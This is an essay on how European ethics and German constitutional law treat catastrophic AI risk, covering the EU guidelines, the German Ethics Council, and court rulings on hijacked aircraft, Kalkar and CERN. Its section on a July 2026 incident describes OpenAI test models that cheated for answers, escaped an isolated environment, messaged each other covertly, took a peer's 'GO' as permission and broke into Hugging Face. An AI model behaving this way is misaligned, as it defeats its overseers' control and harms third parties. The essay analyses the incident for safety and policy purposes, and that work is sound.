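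A report by the law firm Freshfields independently supports part of this account. It said that an earlier, leaked draft had contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The published draft replaced these with "critical concerns".

The red lines were removed by December 2018, before the public consultation began, while the passage on AGI was shortened between December and April 2019. These were separate decisions, so pressure from industry over the red lines does not prove that industry also caused the later cut.

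The red line on uncontrollable AI was probably a greater loss for addressing catastrophic risk than the passage on AGI, which only called for attention and research. A rule against using AI that people cannot control would have applied directly to a system that keeps running after its owner orders it to stop. It was also an absolute prohibition, the kind of rule that fits most easily into an ethics of dignity.

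Häggström published comments on the draft in January 2019. Towards the end of the group's work, he and Metzinger wrote some text together for the guidelines, but none of it reached the final version. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment and his view that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. He also agreed with Metzinger that the guidelines' legal anchoring in European fundamental values was "excellent" and that the guidelines were still the best in the world. In the passage Häggström quoted, Metzinger complained that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, which is more accurate than saying the guidelines ignored them. Both men wanted more about long-term risk, yet they praised the rights-based foundation and blamed something else for the loss.

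### The coordinator's version

Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reports that no other subject caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, which the expert group's members debated until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The public comments showed the same split.

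Smuha's account differs from Metzinger's over who was on which side. She writes that the divisions on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow the stakeholder groups at all. Some members' records outside the group make this believable. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher whose work supplied the draft's five principles, had written in 2016 that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible". Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who belonged to the group through an investment company, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. We can't infer from this what either man argued in the meetings, but a simple contest between worried ethicists and dismissive businesspeople seems unlikely.

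Smuha also points out that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its view. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion and none did, so Metzinger signed too. This defence is weaker than it looks, because when everyone has to agree, blocking a sentence is easier than inserting one. Members who thought AGI was fantasy could get most of what they wanted by refusing to compromise. Smuha had worked for the Commission on the guidelines and had reasons to present the process as fair, while Metzinger had reasons to explain a defeat.

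Another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, supported the general complaint about how the Commission treated its ethicists. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a 2020 Tagesspiegel Background article on the Commission's plans for AI regulation, he and Metzinger wrote that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They objected to the Commission's silence on autonomous weapons and to its crude division of AI into high-risk and low-risk sectors. Their complaints did not include AGI, so the article does little to explain why the group had cut that passage.

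### Dignity, evidence or commercial interest?

No one in these accounts argues that catastrophe lies outside the ethics of dignity. The final guidelines contain a rule that could have covered it. Smuha reports that the group decided that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form". This rule could support a ban on a system that its developers cannot control.

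The framework may still have had an indirect effect. The group wanted to turn rights into instructions a company could follow, and it is hard to write a checklist item about hypothetical AGI for a firm that sells recruitment software. But this difficulty comes from writing a practical guide for today's products, so a group that based its ethics on total welfare would have had it too.

Doubts about the evidence best explain why the group cut nearly all discussion of AGI from the guidelines. They fit Smuha's description of the dispute, and they appear in the final footnote, where the group noted that many people thought possibilities such as AGI unrealistic. They also explain why the group kept autonomous weapons in.

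Commercial interest has better support as an explanation for the loss of the red lines. It may also have contributed to the AGI cut, since the Commission wanted the guidelines to help European companies compete, and some public comments pushed in the same direction. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that campaigns for wider use of data and AI, complained about the draft's negative tone and warned the group not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". On the other side, the Cambridge centre CSER proposed methods such as learning from cybersecurity specialists and trying different degrees of openness in research in its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

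In *Applied ethics*, a short article in *Frontiers in Science*, Metzinger (2025) blames "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists", who he says were still dismissing artificial consciousness when the guidelines appeared. He argues that conscious machines whose goals conflicted with ours would be much more dangerous than unconscious ones, because consciousness would probably help them adapt to new situations and reflect on their own thinking. But he considers the most immediate risk to be that people will wrongly believe machines are conscious, and one of his remedies is to stop language models from calling themselves "I". His objections to the guidelines were always at least as much about machine suffering as about human extinction.

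The case is strong evidence against the idea that catastrophic risk never arises in European ethics. The risk came up in a process built on dignity and rights, and the members took it seriously enough to argue over it. But the case also gives some support to the part of the exclusion claim that concerns conflict, because the members argued more about AGI than about anything else.

Whether the cut should last depends partly on the reason for it. In 2018 the group could truthfully write that all AI was domain-specific, but this no longer describes the leading models, so an objection that AGI is unrealistic has become much weaker since 2019. An objection that AGI falls outside human dignity would not have changed in strength, but there is no sign that the group ever made it.

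## If machines cannot act, can they cause a catastrophe?

Yes, because a catastrophe depends on what a machine's operations do to people, whether or not those operations count as actions. Still, the German Ethics Council's account of action provides the best basis for a conceptual argument for excluding catastrophic risk. On that argument, software that cannot act cannot seize power or escape from anyone, however capable it becomes. The argument would still apply if the doubts about evidence behind the expert group's 2019 cuts were resolved.

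### What counts as an action

The German Ethics Council reserves the word "action" for activity that is purposive, intentional and controlled. A sneeze, for example, isn't an action, although it affects other people in the room. The Council holds that software has no intentions of its own, so calling its operations actions is paradoxical, even when they are complex and change the world. The Council adds that software has neither theoretical reason, the ability to form justified beliefs, nor practical reason, the ability to decide what to do.

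The Council therefore holds that only natural persons who can change their surroundings in a purposeful and controlled way can bear moral responsibility. If a machine met that condition, people would have to treat it as a person, which the Council considers inappropriate now and in the foreseeable future. So responsibility stays with the people behind the system, sometimes through the institutions they work for.

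The claim that machines cannot act is partly a choice of definition. The Council writes that it "seems sensible" to reserve the narrow sense of action for humans, to avoid stretching the idea of an actor too far. It acknowledges a broader sense, debated since about 2000, in which a system might act when humans have handed a decision over to it completely. Choosing the narrow definition doesn't change how much damage a machine can do. But the claim that software has no intentions rests on a philosophy of mind, not just on a definition.

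### Digital humanism

That philosophy is close to digital humanism, whose best-known German advocate, Julian Nida-Rümelin, was one of the Council's deputy chairs when it wrote the opinion. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who describe their book as the groundwork of digital humanism, distance themselves from people who expect an apocalypse, because they trust human reason, and from enthusiasts, because they think digital technology has systematic limits. In his article *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin argues that utopians and dystopians share a hidden assumption that technology will determine what happens.

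In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin rejects what he calls "strong AI", the thesis that there is no categorical difference between what computers do and human thought. He also rejects "weak AI", the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thought and decisions.

Nida-Rümelin argues against strong AI using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. An English speaker is locked in a room with piles of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for matching some shapes to others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person inside, who understands no Chinese, follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker could have written. Nida-Rümelin concludes that a system can be functionally equivalent to someone who understands Chinese but have no understanding, intentions or expectations. The Council uses the same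 example against functionalism, the theory that mental states consist entirely in the functions they perform.

Suppose the questions passed into Searle's Chinese room are about how to get into a hospital's computer network, and someone has connected the room to a computer that carries out its answers. The person in the room still understands nothing, but the intrusion goes ahead. Searle's argument may well show that the room doesn't think, but the room can still harm the hospital.

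The arguments against weak AI matter more for catastrophe, because they would limit what computers can do. One relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Nida-Rümelin takes this to show that the mind does not work like an algorithm. Logicians have long disputed that reading, partly because the theorem covers only consistent systems and nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent. Even if he is right, it would follow only that people can do some things computers can't, which leaves open whether the things computers can do are harmful.

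His other argument is about innovation. If people worked as deterministically as computers, he argues, we could in principle foresee all future knowledge, and nothing would be genuinely new. Since people do innovate, he thinks it more plausible that computers cannot simulate all human deliberation. This suggests that software only recombines what its makers put in. But OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had found and used a previously unknown flaw in a widely used type of software. Nida-Rümelin could reply that a security flaw is a small discovery, not the kind of innovation he meant. That seems fair, but a system may need only small discoveries to be dangerous.

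### The only sharp line in the Council's classification

Of the Council's three kinds of AI, narrow and broad AI differ only by degree, while strong AI would be a "qualitative leap". The classification's only sharp distinction is therefore between AI with an inner life and AI without one.

A machine with the feelings of a mouse and few other abilities would fit none of these categories, because strong AI has to go beyond a perfect simulation of human thought. A dangerously capable system without feelings would count as broad AI, as would an ordinary chatbot, so a minister could not tell from the category alone which of the two to worry about.

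The Council mentions another definition, on which strong AI is comparable or superior to humans in ability. That definition would at least have separated the two systems. The Council probably preferred the definition about inner life because it wanted to know whether a machine could ever be a person. The inner-life definition is better for that question but much less useful for deciding which machines are dangerous.

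### The argument for exclusion in steps

The strictest version of the argument goes like this:

1. An action is purposive, intentional and controlled.
2. Software has no intentions of its own.
3. So software does not act.
4. A takeover, or any loss of control, would require software to act.
5. So no AI system can take over or get out of control.
6. AI can therefore contribute to a catastrophe only as a tool that people misuse or a device that breaks down, and ordinary ethics and engineering already deal with both.

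The Council asserts only the first three steps. Anyone who wants to exclude catastrophic risk on principle has to add the others.

Software does not have to act for people to lose control of it, because loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A driver whose brakes fail on a mountain road has lost control of the lorry, even though the lorry has no intentions. The word "takeover" can suggest otherwise because it sounds like a coup, which needs plotters. Many philosophers would dispute the claim that software has no intentions, and they have argued over machine minds for decades, but we can grant the claim and still assess the risk.

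A defender of the argument can answer that failed brakes are a breakdown, which the last step already covers. This reply has merit. A runaway lorry follows the slope and doesn't look for a way around a barrier. If AI systems were like lorries, catastrophic AI risk would be a branch of ordinary technical safety, and the Council's pages on infrastructure would cover much of it. The argument for exclusion holds unless something exists between a deliberate act and a breakdown.

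### Goals without feelings

When an opponent blocks a chess program's attack on the king, the program switches to another attack. The best way to predict its next move is to assume that it will play whatever helps it win, which doesn't require believing that it hates losing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who discussed chess computers in 1971, called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance".

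A system is goal-directed in this functional sense if its outputs tend towards the same result from many starting points and change to reach it by another route when something blocks the first. This definition does not include consciousness, emotion or insight. Words such as "search" and "try" can describe this pattern in software without implying that the software experiences anything.

The German Ethics Council itself explains how software comes to behave like this. In reinforcement learning, it writes, an algorithm optimises its activity for particular goals and gets feedback after each round on whether the last attempt brought it closer to them. Developers choose how to score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a correct answer scores 1 however the system got it, and an honest failure scores 0, training favours stealing the answer over failing honestly,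 unless the developers notice the theft and penalise it.

Even a thermostat roughly satisfies this definition, but its only means is switching the heating on or off. A system becomes more dangerous as it gains more means and can get around more obstacles. These are differences of degree, like the one between narrow and broad AI, so a system can become dangerous without changing in kind.

Passwords, computing power and access to more machines also help a system with almost any task, and a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. Software could therefore evade a shutdown without fearing death, because evading it earns a higher score.

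### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of that environment, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

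The models were looking for answers to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Before the incident, none of its models had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the models' messages were among those 198. Most of the copies involved already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating. They carried on because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that the marking software also checked how they had found it. The software didn't check this, so the break-in earned them no extra marks.

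This behaviour meets both conditions for goal-directedness. OpenAI closed off some routes in early July and rebuilt the shared software that the models had misused, but by 8 July the models had found another way onto the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the tests, which is consistent with goal-directedness. However, some copies of the models refused to take part, and others objected to particular steps.

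Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 logged events. The attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

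The incident was a temporary and partial loss of control. For more than a week, nobody at OpenAI was directing or correcting systems that had got out of their test environment, because nobody who could stop them understood what was happening. Once staff understood, they could end the test runs. Nobody died, and it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

But the argument for exclusion fails whether or not the models had intentions. If they had none, people lost control of software that was not acting, so the premise that loss of control requires action is false. If they did have intentions, software can act, and the argument fails two steps earlier.

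### The same events in the Council's vocabulary

| Ordinary description | In the Council's terms |
|---|---|
| The models wanted the answers | OpenAI's staff set a task, and the software's operations tended towards the answers |
| The models attacked Hugging Face | The software changed Hugging Face's systems without intending to |
| One model gave another permission | Nobody gave permission, because only a person can |
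| The models went rogue | People failed to control software for which they remained responsible |
| Hugging Face suffered an attack | The software reduced what Hugging Face's staff were able to do |

The bottom row draws on a passage near the end of the German Ethics Council's summary, where the Council writes that machines strongly influence people's capacity to act "even if they are not acting themselves", and can considerably expand or diminish people's options. Staff at Hugging Face had their options diminished in this way when they worked around the clock to revoke credentials and rebuild machines, presumably instead of doing something they would have preferred.

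The Council denies that machines act, but its central question, whether AI expands or diminishes human authorship, can still apply to a catastrophe. A system that disabled a region's hospitals would diminish the options of every patient there and leave those who died with none. If nobody could stop the system, people would also have lost the effective control that the Council says they must not lose to AI. The Council was probably thinking of slower changes, such as having to adapt to unwanted technology, but it set no upper limit on how severe the loss could be.

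One exchange between copies of the model shows how the Council's distinctions can be useful. A copy paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, writing in its reasoning that harm to real infrastructure was unauthorised. Another copy posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. On the Council's account, this was not authorisation, because no person was involved. A rule that software may take permission only from an identifiable person would follow naturally from that account, and it would have forbidden this step.

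The retelling is less useful for predicting what happens next. Describing the software only as a tool in careless hands rightly leads people to look for whoever was careless, but a security team also has to guess which route the software will try once the first one is closed. To do that, the team needs to know what the software's behaviour tends towards, and the Council's terms for action and responsibility don't help. Its short passage on reinforcement learning, where it does refer to goals, would have been a better place to start.

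### Keeping the blame on people

Press coverage of the incident illustrates a practical advantage of the Council's refusal to call machines agents. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, could easily lead a reader to conclude that the model was the culprit and OpenAI another of its victims.

OpenAI's later account contains plenty of human failings:

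- The company had not applied to these tests the protections that it used for customers. In a later experiment, its normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
- It had software for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had by August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.
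- A team noticed the models' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how serious this was.
- Earlier training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

OpenAI writes that the models took dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is true of the break-in itself, but people had made all the decisions on this list. The Council introduces negligence by pointing out that an unintended result can still count against someone who could have foreseen it. The warning signs in May make a charge of negligence at least arguable.

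In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin writes that digital humanism does not let people pass responsibility on to the "supposed autonomy" of machines. In a joint interview with him for bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Klaus Staudacher said that no machine would relieve us of weighing reasons, at least as long as AI is based on algorithms. Companies have an obvious interest in claiming that the machine decided, because then perhaps nobody has to pay for any harm.

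All of this is compatible with a functional account of goals. German law already treats animals this way. A dog that chases a cyclist is pursuing a goal, but no court holds the dog responsible, and its keeper generally has to pay for the injuries. A prosecutor could likewise treat OpenAI's models as goal-directed when working out what happened, but not as responsible when deciding whom to charge.

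### The Karlsruhe review

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, make a different case against taking loss of control seriously. They reviewed academic arguments that AI might escape human control, looking for hidden assumptions, to judge whether such futures are plausible enough to deserve politicians' attention.

On 27 September 2024, the reviewers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for works that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI. They found 233 results, which fell to 188 after they removed duplicates and 110 after they screened the abstracts. They excluded another 29 while reading, which left 81 papers in English. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these.

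Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Many papers calculated dates and probabilities for events that had never happened. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies or politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise.

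They are right to reject arguments for catastrophic risk that depend on machine consciousness, and the Council would agree, but those are the weaker arguments. The review also quotes the philosopher Leonard Dung, who suggests that a dangerous system would presumably need to be better than humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and reasonably competent in many others. A system could have all of these abilities without an inner life.

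Bareis and colleagues discuss such definitions as part of the same tendency to compare machines with people, and they criticise the literature for a functionalist theory of mind. However, describing what a system's behaviour tends towards doesn't require any theory of what minds are. Bareis and colleagues don't say how many of the 81 papers rely on consciousness and how many only on abilities, so it is hard to tell how much of the literature their objection affects.

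The review's search probably also missed much relevant work. Much technical research on why AI systems cheat or ignore instructions doesn't use words such as "extinction" or "rogue", and much of it appears outside the journals that the review's databases cover. The review acknowledges that these databases leave out some scientific views, though it focuses on critics of existential risk who publish elsewhere.

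### The review after July 2026

The journal accepted the review in November 2025, eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Bareis and colleagues treated AI beyond human control as a speculative future that nobody could prove or disprove, only judge more or less plausible. The break-in, which Hugging Face reported to law enforcement, was a small version of that future. It counts against the review's verdict on controllability, and "wishful worry" describes it poorly.

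Bareis and colleagues also suspected that companies that build AI gain attention by warning about it. OpenAI did call the incident a "warning shot", and a company that says its models are dangerously capable is also advertising them. But OpenAI's marketing can't explain the account that Hugging Face published five days before OpenAI admitted involvement, when Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

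The incident supports the review on other points. There was no sudden explosion of intelligence. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, almost ten weeks before OpenAI's alarm went off, and staff had several chances to notice. The causes included shared software, impossible test questions and poor communication between teams, the kind of technical and social conditions that Bareis and colleagues wanted researchers to study. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the tests once it knew what the models were doing. A system that had copied itself onto machines elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

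We cannot work out a probability of extinction from the incident either. A break-in would cause mass death only after further steps, such as gaining access to a power grid or to the means of making a pathogen, and the events of July are little evidence of how likely those steps are. Bareis and colleagues' distrust of precise figures still seems justified. But a government can require companies to keep test systems isolated, monitor them and report escapes without first agreeing on a probability.

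## Do fundamental rights require protection against unlikely catastrophes?

In Germany, fundamental rights require protection against unlikely catastrophes as long as someone can explain how the catastrophe would come about. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that people have to put up with purely hypothetical dangers. The constitution might therefore already require the government to make AI companies isolate and monitor their test systems.

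This is a little surprising, because human dignity looks like a poor basis for thinking about disasters. Each person has dignity individually, and one person's cannot be added to another's. People not yet conceived have no rights that anyone could violate today. The Court has also refused, in a famous case, to weigh some people's lives against others'.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed after the authorities met his demands. With this incident and the September 2001 attacks in mind, parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane. The minister could do so only if the hijackers meant to kill people with the plane and nothing else would stop them.

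Six people who often flew challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose. The court also found that the law violated human dignity, because passengers on a hijacked plane can't influence what happens to them, and a state that shoots the plane down treats them as objects, "killed as a means to save others".

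Defenders of the law argued that the passengers would soon die anyway. The judges answered that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left to live. They also doubted that anyone on the ground could know the passengers were doomed, since a pilots' association had told them that the hijackers' motives would usually remain guesswork until the end. The state's duty to protect the people below did not justify shooting down the passengers, because the state may protect people only by constitutional means. Shooting down an empty plane, or one with only attackers on board, would not have violated human dignity.

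This argument doesn't depend on how many people are on the ground. The answer would be the same for 200 passengers and a stadium of 50,000 people. Anyone who assesses extinction risk by multiplying its probability by the number of deaths will find that hard to accept.

But the ruling is about killing innocent people, and hardly any proposal for reducing catastrophic AI risk involves killing anyone. An order to test a system or switch it off costs a company money and limits its freedom to do business, which German law allows in proportion to what is at stake. A harder case would be a runaway system that the authorities could stop only by cutting the electricity to a whole region, including patients on ventilators. A law authorising that would closely resemble the one the judges struck down. However, the judges left open whether people might have to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims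 to destroy the whole community. They did not need to decide this because the hijackings covered by the law do not threaten the existence of the state.

### Expected lives and individual complaints

Longtermists do add up lives, including those that people may live in the distant future. *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay on longtermism, quotes a well-known calculation by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", and gives his most cautious estimate as 10^16 future human lives, or ten million billion. This is the total if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for about a century.

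Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. With the 8 billion people now alive, that saves 80 lives in expectation. With 10^16 lives at stake, it saves 100 million. By the second count, this imperceptible change is worth more than rescuing a million people from certain death.

| Cut in extinction risk | Gain for each living person | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, 10^16 future people |
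|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth of one percentage point | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
| One percentage point | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 trillion |

The second column matters most for an ethics that considers people one at a time. One in a hundred million is roughly the risk of dying on a car journey of a few kilometres, and no one could reasonably complain that the government had declined to spend billions to protect them from it. One in a hundred is about the risk a German resident would face from three hundred years of road traffic at current death rates. Every living person would have a serious complaint against a company that imposed that risk on them, even if humanity were going to end next century for some other reason.

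This way of thinking is called contractualism. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. We test a principle by comparing individual complaints, so a million mild headaches don't outweigh one death. German constitutional law differs from contractualism, but both start from what one can justify to each person.

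Comparing only the chances each person faces now has an awkward consequence for AI. Suppose a patient has a fatal disease that faster AI research would cure in time. The patient will die if research is delayed, while everyone else faces only a 1% chance of death if it goes ahead. On this view, the patient has the stronger complaint and 8 billion people would have to accept the risk, which can't be right. A contractualist can reply that the risks are not independent. If the disaster happens, everyone dies, and each of them then has a complaint as grave as the patient's. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally serious complaints. But this reply also means taking seriously a tiny chance of killing everyone, so contractualists still need a way to decide which chances are too small to count.

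The two approaches largely agree about a 1% risk, but they disagree about tiny risks and about disasters that humanity would survive. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. For someone who judges outcomes by living people's complaints, the 99% war is already almost as bad as an outcome can be.

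They can also disagree about whose life to save. The *Philosophy Against the Present* essay quotes a 2013 dissertation in which Nicholas Beckstead concluded that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, because richer people's innovation and productivity do more for later generations. An ethics of equal dignity is incompatible with that conclusion, however much more richer people contribute.

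### Who would extinction wrong?

Longtermists can say that extinction would be a disaster because it would prevent trillions of good lives, but contractualists can't, since someone who is never conceived can't have a complaint.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that extinction is wrong mainly because of what it does to people who exist. It might kill them early and painfully, or leave the last of them in despair. On her view, if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered for it, no one would be wronged. Many people will find this view too weak, but it still implies that the extinction people fear from AI would be wrong, because it would kill billions who want to go on living.

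Kant's writings suggest another complaint that living people could make. His essay on universal history (1784) argues that human reason develops fully only in the species, over many generations. Much of what people do makes sense only if others carry it on. Samuel Scheffler similarly argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that if we learned humanity would end soon after our own deaths, we would probably lose interest in things like cancer research, even though our own lives would be no shorter.

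Parfit's non-identity problem makes duties to future people harder to explain. A government's decision to introduce AI quickly or slowly will affect where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they conceive. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Suppose the fast policy leaves the people alive then in a dangerous world, but with lives worth living. They can't say it made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born.

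The best reply is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. In a 1986 article, the philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, people alive in 2100 will have a right not to face lethal dangers that others created carelessly, whatever else those choices did for them. This reply suits an ethics of dignity better than one of welfare, because Kant always located the wrong in how one treats a person, not in the total outcome. The reply is less convincing if the danger was unavoidable, or if the people of 2100 would gladly accept it as a condition of existing.

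The reply also protects only those who will exist. If an AI system caused a catastrophe in 2060, many of its victims would be people not yet conceived today, and their right to life would count as much as anyone's. But anyone whose birth the catastrophe prevented, such as people who would have lived in 2200, would never acquire rights. The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) summarises Christoph Herrler's argument that the living must ensure future generations can exercise their human rights as fully as possible. That is a strong reason not to leave people a ruined planet. It is much less clear whether it gives us any reason to ensure that there are people at all, and Hans Jonas needed a separate argument for that.

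### The reactor at Kalkar

German judges have dealt with improbable disasters for decades, mostly because of nuclear power. In 1972 the authorities issued the first partial permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more plutonium than it uses, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A higher court thought plutonium was so dangerous that parliament should have written much more specific rules, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

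In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, interpreting it to require that the probability of an accident be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the consequences would be. Marburger (1981), writing on the law of technical safety, noted that even a remote possibility of harm can count as a legal danger in exceptional cases.

The judges added a lower limit to this reasoning, which may otherwise look like the longtermists' multiplication. They said that demanding absolute safety would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out nearly every technology that needs a licence, so the state has to rely on estimates based on practical reason. Risks below the limit are "residual risk", which all citizens must bear as part of living in their society. A strict calculation of expected lives has no such limit, so any probability above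 zero can outweigh everything else if the number of future people is large enough.

Parliament can still refuse a risk that the constitution allows it to tolerate. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer from a pro-nuclear group, quotes the Kalkar passage to argue that Germany's exit from nuclear power was unconstitutional because politicians had arbitrarily abandoned practical reason. The Court had largely upheld the exit two years earlier. A legislature could likewise protect people from AI risks more than the constitution requires.

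Two other parts of the Kalkar decision are relevant to AI. The Federal Constitutional Court held that all organs of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and that parliament may have to reconsider a law when unexpected developments undermine it. The court therefore approved of wording that ties safety to "existing scientific knowledge" instead of fixed limits. A rule that requires only generally recognised methods lags behind the technology, while one that refers to current science becomes stricter as researchers discover new hazards.

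The second part is less helpful. The judges accepted that parliament had not yet examined the long-term consequences of breeder reactors, since Kalkar was only a prototype and nobody would decide on industrial use before the 1990s. This was sensible for a reactor, although a prototype can have an accident too. The same reasoning fits AI badly because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so examining the consequences only at large-scale use would have been too late.

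### The case about the end of the world

The closest precedent for AI concerns a particle accelerator. CERN, the European nuclear research organisation near Geneva, wanted to collide protons at higher energies than any laboratory had reached, and according to some theories, this could create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them would grow and swallow the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for lower energies until experiments had disproved the danger.

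The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) turned her down but took the principle seriously. The decision sets out the rules roughly as follows:

- The greater the risk to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must take effective protective measures.
- If many people could suffer serious harm, it can be enough that the authorities recognise a tendency towards it in advance.
- Current science and technology must practically rule out harm of "apocalyptic" proportions as a consequence of a scientific project.
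- If a catastrophe is possible in a way that one can follow, and scientists discuss it or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself helping to create the risk, it must stop.
- A merely hypothetical chain of causes, beyond reasonable doubt of this kind, is residual risk.

The second rule helps explain how this fits with the aircraft ruling. The number of lives at stake affects how urgently the state must protect people, but not whether it may kill. An ethics of dignity can therefore give weight to the size of a disaster without letting anyone trade one person's life for several others.

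The woman lost because she could not show that a danger existed. The judges found her ["unable to give a coherent account"](*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010)) of how her fears would come true, according to a news report on the decision.

Even the few scientists who thought the scenario possible said only that nobody had refuted it. Most physicists thought it had been refuted, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in the atmosphere all the time, and some very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes destroyed whatever they met. The Federal Constitutional Court added that the state does not have to disprove isolated warnings, since otherwise officials could no longer tell relevant warnings from prophecies.

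The decision came from a small chamber that refused to hear the complaint, so it carries less weight than a judgment by one of the Court's two full senates. But the decision relies on Kalkar, and its rules plainly apply to harm on the scale of human extinction.

### How would a complaint about AI fare?

Someone who brought a similar complaint about AI would have a better case than the woman in Zurich. Advanced AI has no natural precedent, so there is no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays. The warnings about AI aren't isolated either. The complainant could also use real events to describe some of the steps towards catastrophe, such as the models' escape from OpenAI's test environment. The later steps, from a break-in to mass death, would be harder to establish, and a sceptical judge might call them hypothetical.

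The complainant wouldn't have to put a number on the risk, which Bareis and colleagues doubt anyone can do. Under the 2010 test, the issue is whether the possibility is comprehensible and whether experts can exclude it, which people can argue about with evidence.

The state's duty to protect arises easily, but courts rarely find a breach of it. They do so only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are completely unsuitable or inadequate, or fall well short of their goal. The government has to consult the available science and assess the risk, but it can then choose between conflicting expert opinions, and judges will not replace its assessment with their own. A government sued over catastrophic AI risk could point to the EU's AI Act and would probably win.

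The state's duty also depends on who creates the risk. If a university trained a dangerous model with public money, the case would come closer to the strict rule that the state must stop taking part. Most leading systems, however, come from private companies abroad. Germany can restrict their work within its borders but can influence it elsewhere only through trade rules and diplomacy.

### Climate change and later freedom

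In 2021 the Court considered a danger that was much more certain and much slower. Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but included little about the years after that. The complainants included children, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal. Among other things, they claimed a right to a future in accordance with human dignity. The Court left open whether such a right exists (Ecologic Institute, 2021).

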